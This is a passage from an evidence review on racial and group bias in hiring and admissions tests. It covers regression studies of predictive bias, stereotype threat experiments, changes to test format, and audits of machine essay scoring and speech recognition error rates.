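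Intercepts differed more clearly than slopes. Among the 70 studies without a significant difference in slopes, 26 had significantly different intercepts, and White employees had the higher intercept in 25 of those. In the median study, White employees received ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than Black employees with the same score.

An employer would probably use one regression line fitted to everyone. For Black employees with average scores for their group, such a line overpredicted performance by a median of 0.13 standard deviations. The overprediction was 0.05 for those who scored one standard deviation lower and 0.18 for those who scored one standard deviation higher. It grows with the score because the common line is slightly steeper than the line for Black employees.

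The committee concluded that the scores would not systematically underestimate Black applicants' performance, but it didn't consider this a sufficient reason to use the test. Because the correlations were low and the score gap was large, selecting Black applicants by score without considering race would exclude a great many of them and barely raise the average performance of those selected.

### The dispute over the method

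By 2010 most specialists accepted that tests either predict equally well for Black and White people or overpredict Black people's performance. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of test bias research in preemployment testing*, argued that the usual regression method would tend to produce this result even if it were false. They simulated 3,185,000 combinations of sample size, test reliability, range restriction and other conditions, with 5,000 samples for each. The method often missed real differences in slope and often found intercept differences that appeared to favour the minority group when the simulated populations had none.

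Both criticisms have merit. Samples with few minority employees make differences in slope hard to detect, as the committee had recognised. Unreliable scores also make even an invariant test overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance, as the earlier worked example showed.

However, unreliability can explain only a small part of what the committee found. Suppose the groups' average abilities are one standard deviation apart, ability correlates 0.30 with performance and the test's reliability is 0.80. Unreliability would then produce a difference in intercepts of 0.30 × (1 − 0.80) × 1, or 0.06 standard deviations of performance. The median difference in the GATB studies was about four times as large. Whatever its source, the overprediction is also real for an employer, because people from different groups with the same score perform differently on average. The critique does more to weaken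 the further claim that overprediction shows a test favours Black applicants.

Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, avoided the disputed method by calculating overprediction from other researchers' pooled results. In the basic calculation, if the groups' scores differ by d and the correlation between score and performance is r, the White regression line predicts a performance gap of r × d. If the actual gap is larger, the line overpredicts Black employees' performance. After correcting the inputs for range restriction and unreliable ratings, Berry and Zhao found that tests typically overpredicted Black employees' performance in both simple and complex jobs, whether or not the slopes differed.

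This approach can get even the direction of the prediction error wrong when the score gap, the performance gap and the correlation come from different jobs and people. In 2020, Berry and others combined pooled estimates in this way and concluded that tests underpredicted Hispanic employees' performance by 0.21 standard deviations. *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021), which Berry also co-wrote, instead used 119 studies that each reported all three for the same people. It found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on the corrections. The conclusion that tests overpredict Black employees' performance is safer, because the GATB studies compared scores and ratings within each workplace and also found overprediction.

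*Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* (Gardner and Deadrick, 2008) is one exception. It studied 972 garment workers who had taken the GATB, and used objective measures of performance, so a supervisor's prejudice could not have lowered the results. The correlation was higher for Black than for White workers, and a common cut-off would have underpredicted Black applicants' performance. The study covers only one company, though the National Research Council's committee had also found that the test predicted better for Black employees in some of 72 studies. Employers therefore have good reason not to assume that the average result holds in their own workplaces.

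Few employers could check this. Roth and colleagues estimated how many minority employees a study needs so that the corrected correlation is not off by more than 5% on average. They arrived at 53 for an employer filling a medium-complexity job by hiring half of its applicants, a fifth of them from the minority group. Even then, a single study's correlation would have a standard error of about 0.14, nearly as large as the correlations themselves.

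### College grades and the SAT's verbal sections

Studies of college students have much larger samples. Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, answered the 2010 critique with data on more than 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008. They predicted first-year grades from SAT scores and school grades together. Allowing the intercepts to differ between groups explained an extra 0.4% to 3.2% of the variation in college grades, and allowing the slopes to differ explained an extra 0.1% to 1.3%. A single equation for all groups overpredicted the grades of Black and Hispanic students and underpredicted those of women. Both researchers worked for the College Board, but they published enough of the data for their critics to reanalyse it.

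*Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016) compared predictions across colleges, using the same cohorts that Culpepper and colleagues later used in their factor study. On average, Black students earned 0.19 grade points less than White students with the same SAT scores and school grades, and Hispanic students earned 0.10 less. These gaps varied widely between colleges, and some of the variation remained after Aguinis and colleagues allowed for sample size, range restriction and other statistical causes. They argued that Mattern and Patterson had found little bias only because overprediction at some colleges had offset underprediction at others.

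Their estimates suggest that such offsetting was uncommon for Black students with average scores and grades. Once chance variation is removed, the Black–White difference in intercepts had a standard deviation of about 0.09 grade points across cohorts. If the differences follow a bell curve around the average of 0.19, the equation overpredicted these students' grades in about 98% of cohorts. The corresponding figure for Hispanic students is about 92%. Colleges therefore differed mostly in how much the equation overpredicted grades.

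The analysis also gives separate slopes for the two verbal sections the SAT then had. With school grades and the other sections held constant, an extra 100 points went with 0.14 more grade points for White students in Writing, but only 0.04 more in Critical Reading. On average, neither slope was significantly different for Black or Hispanic students. The Critical Reading slope differed significantly between Black and White students in 19% of individual cohorts and between Hispanic and White students in 13%, compared with the 5% expected by chance. So the verbal sections predicted about equally well across groups overall, but not at every college. The overprediction cannot be attributed to either section, because the equation has only one intercept for each group.

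The two sides still disagree. *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021), which the College Board funded, combined test scores and school grades into a single measure, as many admissions offices do, and concluded that the familiar racial patterns hold across colleges. Aguinis and Culpepper (2023), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, used a similar combined measure but compared three models: one line for everybody, separate intercepts, and separate intercepts and slopes. They estimated that the model with separate intercepts and slopes would predict new students' grades most accurately in all 247 Black–White comparisons and all 264 Hispanic–White ones.

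Such unanimity is surprising because the average cohort had only about 120 Black students, so a simpler model should have won in some cohorts by chance. The result also doesn't show how large the differences in slope were. Aguinis and Culpepper are more useful on why slopes might differ. They derive the observed slope as the true slope multiplied by the test's reliability, plus the effect of anything else that is related to both ability and grades. If the true slope is 0.50 in both groups but the reliability is 0.90 in one and 0.80 in the other, the observed slopes are 0.45 and 0.40. Other researchers have reported slightly lower reliability for Black than for White students. Extra tutoring could also flatten the line for Black students if a college gives it mainly to those with low scores, raising their grades.

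Another possible cause is the schools students attended. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, followed students who graduated from New York City's public high schools in 2011. They point out that earlier studies did not separate students' race from their schools. Suppose that students from certain schools, whatever their race, earn 0.2 grade points less at college than their scores predict. If half of Black students and a tenth of White students attend those schools, Black students will fall short of their predicted grades by 0.10 on average and White students by 0.02. A study that ignored schools would report the difference as overprediction by race. An employer might see the same pattern if applicants' schools had prepared them differently for the job.

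### Whether the measures of job performance are fair

All of these results depend on how later performance was measured, because unfairly low ratings can exaggerate overprediction or hide underprediction. In the GATB studies, unfair ratings would have to lower Black employees' results by about a quarter of a standard deviation to explain the whole median difference in intercepts.

There is some evidence that ratings are unfair. The National Research Council's committee describes a 1985 review by Kraiger and Ford of 74 studies, 14 of which included Black raters. White raters placed the average White employee above 64% of Black employees. Black raters placed the average Black employee above 67% of White employees. The two groups cannot both be right about the same workers, though they may often have rated different ones. Training the raters made no difference, but the gap in White raters' scores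 was smaller where Black employees made up more of the sample.

Other evidence suggests that biased ratings are not the main cause of the performance gap. In 1986, Ford and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that had both ratings and an objective measure for the same sample. Each type of measure showed a Black–White gap equivalent to about 0.4 standard deviations. A later meta-analysis, *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, found that gaps on objective measures of work quality, work quantity and absenteeism were similar to or somewhat larger than those in ratings.

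Ratings and objective measures agreed overall in the 1986 review, but they differed for direct results such as units produced, accidents and customer complaints. There, the gap was about 0.45 standard deviations in ratings and 0.32 on objective measures. If the excess of 0.13 reflects biased ratings, and the same bias affected the GATB studies, it would explain roughly half of the median difference in intercepts. This is a rough estimate that combines two separate sets of studies.

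Objective measures can be unfair too. Sales depend on the territory a manager assigns, and output depends on the machine and the shift. If Black employees get the worse assignments, the records will understate their ability to do the job, just as a prejudiced rating would.

*A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) was then the largest meta-analysis of the performance gap. Averaged over all measures, White employees scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than Black employees. The gap was larger on measures that depend heavily on knowledge and reasoning, and in unpublished studies.

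The gap in performance is much smaller than the gap of about one standard deviation on general ability tests. Suppose an employer sets a standard that a quarter of White applicants reach. If the groups differ by 0.27 standard deviations, as in performance, 17% of Black applicants reach it too. If they differ by a full standard deviation, as on the tests, only 5% do. Selecting on test scores therefore rejects a far larger share of Black applicants than selecting on performance itself would, even if the test overpredicts their performance. This comparison probably overstates the difference a little, because the performance gap was measured among people who already have jobs and might be larger if employers hired everyone who applied.

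### How well the tests predict job performance now

Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed studies from this century in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023). Across 153 samples and 40,740 people, the average observed correlation between general ability scores and job performance was 0.16. If both follow bell curves, a person who scores in the top half has a 55% chance of performing in the top half. The correlation varied between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.09 after allowing for chance, so it would lie between 0.07 and 0.25 in about two-thirds of settings.

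Older estimates were higher, largely because of statistical corrections. Roth and colleagues list values from 0.31 for simple jobs to 0.45 for complex ones, after correction for range restriction. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that many such corrections were too large. According to SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, earlier researchers had measured range restriction in studies of applicants hired using the test, then applied the same correction to studies of existing employees. Employers had not used that test to select these employees, so their scores were probably less restricted.

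The 2022 analysis, which used smaller corrections and allowed for unreliable ratings, estimated the correlation for cognitive ability at 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, had the highest correlation, at 0.42. The correlation was 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.33 for work samples. The figure of 0.16 is not corrected for unreliable ratings, so it is not directly comparable with these. Dividing it by the square root of 0.52, a common rule-of-thumb value for the reliability of ratings, raises it to 0.22.

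Critics think the revision went too far. Oh and colleagues, quoted by Aguinis and Culpepper, argue that the range of existing employees' scores must be restricted to some extent unless employers hired them at random or by methods unrelated to the test. Sackett and colleagues replied that researchers seldom know how those employees were chosen or what the original applicants were like, so they have no sound basis for a correction. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran also objected in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023), stressing that the variation between settings matters as well as the average. Other critics complain that the revision did not separate simple from complex jobs, or that supervisors' ratings don't capture how much employees know about their work.

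The objection about existing employees is sound, since hiring by interview or qualifications also favours people who would do well on a test, but its practical effect may be small. If the spread of scores among employees is 80% of the spread among applicants, the correction raises 0.16 only to 0.20. If it is 60%, the corrected figure is 0.26. The point about complexity matters more to an employer filling a demanding job, because an average over all jobs may be too low for that job.

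The dispute also affects the estimates of overprediction. If the score gap is one standard deviation, the predicted performance gap in standard deviations equals the correlation. McKay and McDaniel's performance gap is 0.27, so a correlation of 0.16 would mean the test overpredicts Black employees' performance by 0.11, while a correlation of 0.31 would mean it underpredicts by 0.04. These figures come from different groups of people, the same weakness that reversed the result for Hispanic employees. To estimate overprediction, an employer needs the score gap, the performance gap and the correlation from people doing the same job.

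## Experiments that change the test or the testing conditions

Most of the studies described so far used scores from ordinary testing conditions, so they cannot show how people would have scored if the test had been different. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a test or different instructions. With enough people, average ability is about the same in each condition, so a difference in average scores must come from the change in the test or instructions.

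A change affects the racial gap only if it helps or harms one group more than the other. If clearer instructions raise everyone's score by three points, the gap stays the same. Researchers therefore look for an interaction, an effect that differs between groups. Detecting one takes many more participants than detecting a simple effect. Curley and Schmitt changed the wording of individual SAT questions. Other researchers have changed what people believe about the test, which words they have already encountered, how much time they get and how they answer.

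### Steele and Aronson's experiments

In the 1960s, the psychologist Irwin Katz and colleagues found that Black participants did better on part of an IQ test when they believed it measured hand-eye coordination. Few such studies included White participants, so the same instructions might have helped them too. Steele and Aronson (1995), in *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*, compared the two groups directly. They proposed that Black students taking a hard test of intellectual ability also worry about confirming a stereotype, and that this worry, which they called stereotype threat, lowers their scores.

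In their first experiment, Steele and Aronson gave 114 Stanford undergraduates 30 minutes to answer 30 verbal problems, mostly GRE questions that only about 30% of earlier participants had answered correctly. The experimenter told one group that this was a genuine test of their verbal abilities and limitations. A second group heard that the study was about how people solve problems, and that nobody would evaluate their ability. A third group heard much the same, but the experimenter presented the test as a challenge. After adjustment for SAT scores, Black students told that the test measured ability did worse than Black students in the other two groups. However, the interaction between race and instructions was not statistically significant, even when Steele and Aronson left out the challenge group.

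The second experiment used only the first two sets of instructions, with 20 Black and 20 White women, and this time the interaction was significant. Black women who thought the test measured ability finished about 12 questions on average, compared with 19 for the other Black women and 21 for both groups of White women. They got 39% of their attempted questions right, compared with 49% for the other Black women. Much of the effect was therefore that they worked more slowly, which would matter on a hiring test with a tight time limit. Questionnaires did not detect any extra anxiety.

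### What the SAT adjustment means

Steele and Aronson adjusted the students' scores for their earlier SAT results, so the experiments do not show that Black and White students scored equally once the threat was gone, although many readers interpreted them that way. In the second experiment, the Black women had averaged 603 on the SAT and the White women 655.

Suppose that each additional 100 SAT points predicts three more correct answers on the experimental test. The White women would then be expected to answer about 1.6 more questions correctly than the Black women. If they do, the adjusted gap is zero, although the actual gap is 1.6. If threat lowers the Black women's scores by three answers, the adjusted gap becomes 3 and the actual gap 4.6. The experiment was evidence that threat can widen a gap, but it did not show that removing threat closes the existing gap.

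Tomeh and Sackett (2022), in *On the Continued Misinterpretation of Stereotype Threat as Accounting for Black-White Differences*, counted how often other writers make this mistake. They found it in 59 (63%) of 94 journal articles from 2005 to 2019 that compared Black and White test-takers' results, and in 7 of 17 psychology textbooks. An earlier count had found it in 91% of articles, so a correction published in 2004 may have helped.

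A defender of the theory could reply that Black students' SAT scores were too low because they had taken the SAT under threat. If so, they should do better than White students with the same SAT score once the threat is gone. In Steele and Aronson's experiments the two groups did about equally well, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest advantage for Black students. In 2009, Greg Walton and Steven Spencer reported such an advantage in a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments and school programmes. School programmes can raise achievement in ways other than reducing threat, so their results are weaker evidence of how threat affects students during a test.

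The adjustment also assumes that SAT scores predict the new scores equally well in every condition. Wicherts (2005) examined this method in *Stereotype Threat Research and the Assumptions Underlying Analysis of Covariance*. If threat harms high-ability students most, as some versions of the theory hold, SAT scores will predict the new scores less well under threat, and a single adjustment for everyone will be wrong.

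### Threat as a failure of measurement invariance

Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen (2005), in *Stereotype Threat and Group Differences in Test Performance*, connected stereotype threat theory to the formal definition of test bias. If threat lowers the scores of Black test-takers but not their ability, the test is not measurement invariant under those conditions, even if every question is well written.

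Wicherts and colleagues applied factor models to three experiments that had varied stereotype threat to minorities or women, and found that the threat produced measurement bias. If threat lowers every group member's score by the same amount, the group's measurement intercept falls, and if it lowers the scores of the most able members more, the loading falls as well.

Conversely, they concluded that if a test is invariant across two groups, threat is not contributing to the gap between them. Factor analysis would miss a threat effect that lowered every subtest score in proportion to the subtest's loading. But that exact pattern is unlikely if Steele and Aronson are right that threat does most harm on difficult material, because scores should then fall more on hard subtests than on easy ones. The equal intercepts in the Woodcock-Johnson IV are therefore some evidence against a large threat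 effect in that battery, though a child alone with a psychologist may not feel the pressure that a job applicant does.

### Threat in real tests

Experiments in realistic settings have mostly found that stereotype threat has little effect. Wicherts and colleagues describe two field studies by Lawrence Stricker and William Ward in which people took a test whose results counted. Asking about race and sex before the test did not have the same strong effect as in one of Steele and Aronson's experiments, where it lowered Black students' scores. In three laboratory studies designed to resemble job selection, researchers paid participants for high scores, and stereotype threat generally made no difference to Black participants' results.

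Steele and his colleagues answered that a selection test is threatening by nature, so people in the control condition feel the threat too, and the experimenter's extra cue adds little. If so, a null result in a real test could mean either that threat is absent or that everyone in the stereotyped group feels it. Factor studies avoid this problem because they do not need a threat-free condition. For example, Culpepper and colleagues' results for the SAT imply that any effect of threat was about the same size in reading and writing.

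Michael Cullen and others looked for stereotype threat in prediction data instead. If threat harms able people most, the line relating test scores to later performance should bend in the threatened group, but they found no bend for the SAT or the US military's entrance test. Their method depends on the later performance being free of threat. Steele and Aronson had suggested that threat also lowers Black students' college grades, which would help to explain why tests overpredict those grades. Threat could then affect both test scores and later performance, and a prediction study might not reveal it.

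*Stereotype Threat Effects in Settings With Features Likely Versus Unlikely* (Shewach, Sackett and Quint, 2019) provides the broadest evidence, a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies of several stereotyped groups. On average, stereotype threat lowered scores by 0.31 standard deviations. But many laboratory studies use methods that no employer would, such as telling people outright that their group does worse on the test. In the 45 samples with more realistic conditions (3,532 people), the average effect was 0.14. In the few studies that used real tests or paid participants for good results, estimates ranged from zero to 0.14. Shewach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect, so even 0.14 may be too high.

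The true effect varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across realistic settings. If the effects follow a bell curve, threat would slightly raise scores in about a third of those settings. Researchers have also studied the opposite effect, stereotype lift, which is a small boost for people whom the stereotype favours. *Stereotype Lift and Stereotype Threat Effects on Subgroup Mean Differences* (2024) put this boost at 0.09 standard deviations and concluded that most of the gap between groups has other causes.

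Programmes designed to reduce stereotype threat appear to have larger effects. *Effectiveness of stereotype threat interventions* (2021) combined 181 experiments and found that people who received these programmes scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than those who did not. It also found publication bias for some types of programme. In experiments where researchers had first induced the threat themselves, some of the improvement came from undoing that added threat.

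### Replications with Black participants

Small samples are a particular problem in this field. Steele and Aronson's second experiment divided 20 Black participants between two conditions, which gives a margin of error on d of about 0.9 in either direction, although adjusting for SAT scores narrows it somewhat. An experiment that small can detect only a very large effect, so if journals mainly publish significant results, the published effects will be too large on average.

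Later studies have not consistently found the effect. *The effect of stereotypes on black college test scores* describes experiments at a historically Black university that followed earlier designs. Threat had no effect, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a White man. Students there may worry less about the stereotype than Black students at a mostly White university, so the result is better evidence that the theory has limits than that it is wrong. Henderson tested 119 Black students from around the country on GRE-like verbal questions in *Black racial identity protecting against stereotype threat on collegiate academic achievement*, and also found no overall effect. The effect seemed to depend on how the students thought about their racial identity, but the sample is too small to establish this.

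The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* is a much larger preregistered study, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance. It compares three ways of raising threat with three ways of lowering it, and uses incoming results to find the combination with the strongest evidence of an effect. According to *The Challenges and Payoffs of In-Person Big-Team Science*, more than 2,500 Black undergraduates at over 20 US universities took part. If they all contributed to a single comparison, the margin of error on d would be about 0.08, small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.14 from zero. If they were divided equally among nine comparisons, the margin for each would be about 0.24. The team was still finishing its manuscript when Eftekhari (2026) reported on its progress in *2026-August*.

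Supporters and critics of stereotype threat disagree about what a failed replication means. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who used to study stereotype threat, wrote an essay on its "downfall". Murphy published a rebuttal, *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, and Inzlicht returned to the dispute in *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?* (2026). Murphy argues that threat lowers scores only when people are worried about the stereotype, care about the result and find the test challenging, and that many replications did not meet these conditions. She also cites a meta-analysis, accepted for publication, in which the effect on women's mathematics scores has faded over time but the effect of race-based threat has not.

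Murphy's conditions are reasonable, and a demanding hiring test would often meet them. That makes the small effects in realistic studies harder to explain, unless Steele is right that the control groups felt threatened too. Murphy also distinguishes feeling threatened from scoring lower because of it. Applicants may find a test unpleasant because of a stereotype and still score as well as they otherwise would. That would be a good reason to improve the testing conditions, but it would not make the test a biased measure.

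### Teaching everyone the same new words

People who have seen the words before score higher on a vocabulary test. Joseph Fagan and Cynthia Holland tried to separate this advantage from the ability to learn, in experiments published in 2002 and 2007 with Black and White adults, many of them college students. The White participants knew more words on ordinary vocabulary questions. But when Fagan and Holland gave everyone the same chance to learn the meanings of unfamiliar words and then tested them on those words, the two groups did about equally well.

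The 2007 experiments extended this to other kinds of question, such as analogies. The groups did equally well on questions that required only common knowledge or words they had just learned. White participants did better on questions that required the more specialised knowledge found in conventional intelligence tests. Fagan and Holland concluded that unequal access to information explains the racial gap in IQ.

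The experiments do not fully support this conclusion. Students at the same college went through the same admissions process, so they may be more alike in learning ability than Black and White Americans in general, although they still differed in vocabulary. The experiments could also miss a modest gap in learning unless their samples were large, since the margin of error on d is about 0.28 with 100 people in each group. Learning a few words in one session may draw on different skills from building a vocabulary over twenty years. An unreliable learning test would shrink the measured gap but not erase it. With a reliability of only 0.5, a true gap of 0.8 would still appear as 0.57.

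The results are more useful for interpreting vocabulary scores. Fagan and Holland's participants differed in what they knew but apparently learned equally well. An employer who uses the score to judge how quickly recruits will learn technical terms therefore risks what Jencks called labelling bias. Neither study followed participants into jobs, so employers would still need evidence that a test of newly taught words predicts job performance.

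### Time limits and answer formats

Schmitt and Dorans had found that Black and Hispanic candidates worked through the SAT more slowly than matched White candidates, which suggests that extra time might narrow the gap. Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Edward Curley tested this in 2004, using a section of the real SAT that did not count towards the score. Candidates could not tell which section it was, so they had good reason to try. Some had 35 verbal questions to answer in 30 minutes, and others had 27 or 23. The researchers compared results on the 23 questions that all three versions shared.

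In the SAT experiment, cutting the number of questions from 35 to 23 raised the time for each from 51 seconds to 78. This added less than 10 points to verbal scores on the 200–800 scale and did not change the racial gaps. Candidates who scored 400 or below did not benefit, probably because lack of time was not what stopped them from answering. This is good evidence about the SAT, but the classic Wonderlic allows only about 14 seconds per question. Extra time could make much more difference on a test that fast, and the SAT experiment cannot show who would gain.

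Changing the way people answer has had larger effects. In 2007, Bryan Edwards and Winfred Arthur compared multiple-choice questions with questions that required written answers, using a test of academic achievement taken by 197 Black and 258 White people. The gap was 39% smaller with written answers. Unreliable marking is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, although it can shrink a gap. It would have to cut the test's reliability from, say, 0.80 to 0.30, which would make the test a poor predictor of later performance, and the two formats predicted later performance about equally well. Edwards and Arthur attributed the smaller gap to Black participants' more favourable view of the written format. If they are right, the multiple-choice version understated what some Black participants knew.

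Replacing text with video produced the largest change in the score gap. David Chan and Neal Schmitt (1997) gave 113 Black and 128 White psychology students a situational judgement test, which presents problems at work and asks the applicant to choose a response. The students took it either in writing or as acted scenes on video. The gap between Black and White students was 0.95 standard deviations on the written version and 0.21 on the video version. Differences in reading comprehension explained part of the reduction, and the students' opinions of the test explained another part.

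Whether this removed a bias depends on what the test was for. If it was meant to measure judgement, the video removed an irrelevant demand, because the written version was partly a reading test. The video would be a worse measure of verbal ability, since it hardly requires reading. It may also have added a different demand, because viewers can use an actor's tone and expression to judge a situation. Chan and Schmitt did not measure job performance, so their results cannot show which version would lead to better hires. A firm hiring for a call centre might well prefer the video, but one hiring claims handlers, who read letters all day, would need to test reading separately.

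Their estimate is also imprecise because each gap comes from about 120 people. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 standard deviations. The gap on the written test was also unusually large. Deborah Whetzel and colleagues pooled studies of situational judgement tests in 2008 and found an average Black–White gap of only 0.38 standard deviations, so a change of format would usually have less of a gap to reduce.

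### What the changes would mean for a hiring test

The table converts these results into pass rates for an employer whose pass mark admits 25% of White applicants. Every row except the last starts from a gap of one standard deviation, the usual figure for general ability tests. The last row uses Chan and Schmitt's own figures. The calculations assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the full effect found in each experiment would carry over to applicants.

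| Change | Gap before | Gap after | Black pass rate before | Black pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time per question, as on the SAT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% | 5% |
| No stereotype threat, using the effect in realistic conditions | 1.00 | 0.86 | 5% | 6% |
| No stereotype threat, using the average of all studies | 1.00 | 0.69 | 5% | 9% |
| Written answers in place of multiple choice | 1.00 | 0.61 | 5% | 10% |
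| Video in place of a written judgement test | 0.95 | 0.21 | 5% | 19% |

The Black pass rate would have to reach 20% to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Only the video test comes close, largely because it no longer tests reading. The figures for stereotype threat overstate what an employer could achieve, because they assume it could remove the threat entirely. An employer can move questions about race to the end of the application and describe the test neutrally, but it cannot honestly tell applicants that nobody is evaluating them.

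Most participants in these experiments were students, and few had a job at stake. An employer or vendor with enough applicants could randomly assign them to two versions of its own test, as Bridgeman and colleagues did. It would need about 1,600 Black and 1,600 White applicants for each version to reliably detect a change of 0.14 in the gap. A large vendor may test that many people in a month, but few single employers could.

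## Audits of machines that score written and spoken answers

A correct multiple-choice answer earns the same credit whoever gives it, but an essay or recorded answer needs a scorer to judge its quality. If the scorer reacts to dialect, accent or style, equally good answers can get different scores even when the task itself is sound. DIF analysis would miss this bias if the scorer took the same amount off every answer from one group. Many employers now use software for this scoring, especially for recorded video interviews.

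### How software turns an answer into a score

Older essay scorers measure features of the text, such as length, vocabulary and grammatical errors. Developers weight these features to match human scores on a sample of essays. A language model scores the text directly, either after training on scored essays or with only written instructions. For a recorded answer, speech recognition software usually produces a transcript first. Errors can enter at each step.

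| Step | What can go wrong | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Noise or a poor microphone obscures words | Have people listen for bad audio |
| Transcription | The software gets more words wrong for some accents or dialects | Compare with a human transcript of the same answer |
| Scoring | The model gives lower marks for a dialect or style | Score the same content in two dialects |
| Human scores used for training | The model copies the raters' prejudices | Compare with an outcome the raters did not judge |

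### Machine and human scores for essays

In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, ETS researchers Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared human scores with those of e-rater, ETS's feature-based scorer, by gender, ethnicity and country. On GRE essays from that period, the average human and e-rater scores differed notably for some groups. This had little effect on candidates' results because ETS used e-rater only to check the human score, and added another human reader when the two scores were far apart. Candidates lack this safeguard when an employer's software scores every answer without a human reader.

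More recently, ETS researchers compared GPT-4o with human raters on about 13,000 school essays. The Hechinger Report says the 2024 draft of this work found a penalty for Asian American students, but cautions that one study does not prove bias. According to FutureEd, human raters gave 732 essays the top mark of 6, while GPT-4o gave it to only three. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* also found that ChatGPT tended not to give very high or low marks.

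A machine that pulls marks towards the middle could penalise a group without reacting to race. Suppose it halves every essay's distance from a mark of 3. A group that averages 4.4 with human raters drops to 3.7, and a group that averages 3.6 drops to 3.3. The stronger group loses 0.7 marks and the weaker one 0.3, although the machine applied the same rule to everybody. The gap between the groups halves, but so does the spread of marks, so the standardised difference doesn't change. In the ETS sample, Asian American students wrote the strongest essays on average, so a rule like this would lower their average the most. Comparing the machine's marks for students who got the same mark from human raters would help show whether anything else was involved.

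Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested an open-weight language model on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The model, which had been trained on 480 other essays, put 78% of the TOEFL essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as ETS had. Within every band, it gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian. But the bands are broad, and if the European-language essays tended to be nearer the top of each one, the model could have been right to score them higher.

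*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) examined a possible cause of scoring errors, using GPT-4o and more than 25,000 essays. Errors for non-native writers were larger when the model correctly identified them as non-native. The model may have reacted to the writer's background, or the essays that most clearly reveal a second language may be harder to score. These findings matter most for Asian and Hispanic applicants who learned English later, and are weak evidence about Black Americans who grew up speaking it.

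One possible remedy is to train the scorer on more essays from under-represented groups. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li used language models to write the extra essays. Adding these essays could reduce bias even when a model had wrongly guessed the race of an essay's writer, so the benefit may come from more training data rather than from realistic imitation of how a group writes.

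### Speech recognition errors

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said the same phrases, so the main problem was how the systems handled pronunciation.

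*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer systems on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | White speakers | Black speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 1.6 |
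| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 3.0 |

The most accurate system for Black speakers, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, also has the largest ratio of Black to White error rates. In a 100-word answer, it would get eight or nine words wrong for a Black speaker and about three for a White speaker. Whisper-large-v3 has the ratio closest to one, but only because it makes many more errors for White speakers than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B does. An employer therefore needs both the error rates and the ratio. People made these recordings on mobile devices, so differences in equipment or background noise may explain some of the gap.

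Reading aloud also leaves out dialect grammar, which people use when they speak freely in an interview. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, analysed 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. They studied two regular features of the dialect: dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes'", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance more than dropping the consonant, which mostly affected the transcription of that one word. Larger or better-trained versions of the same speech recognition system made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink.

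*Connecting the Dots* (2026) evaluated 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. Performance on minority accents can improve, but the gap with mainstream US English has not reliably narrowed.

On Indian-accented speech, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 often inserted words nobody said, and it turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". A scorer that receives such a transcript may mark a sensible answer as irrelevant. Adding silence to recordings also sharply widened the gap between accents for a smaller version of Whisper, a concern for interviews because people pause to think.

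### Whether transcription errors reach the interview score

In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether transcription errors affect interview scores. They transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, using a human method and four automatic ones, then trained scoring models on each kind of transcript. The commercial services were less accurate for people of colour in nearly all comparisons, but this caused no meaningful bias in the scores. One likely reason is that the models relied on patterns of word use across an interview, so a few wrong words made little difference. A scorer that checks for particular facts or counts grammatical errors could be much more sensitive to transcription errors.

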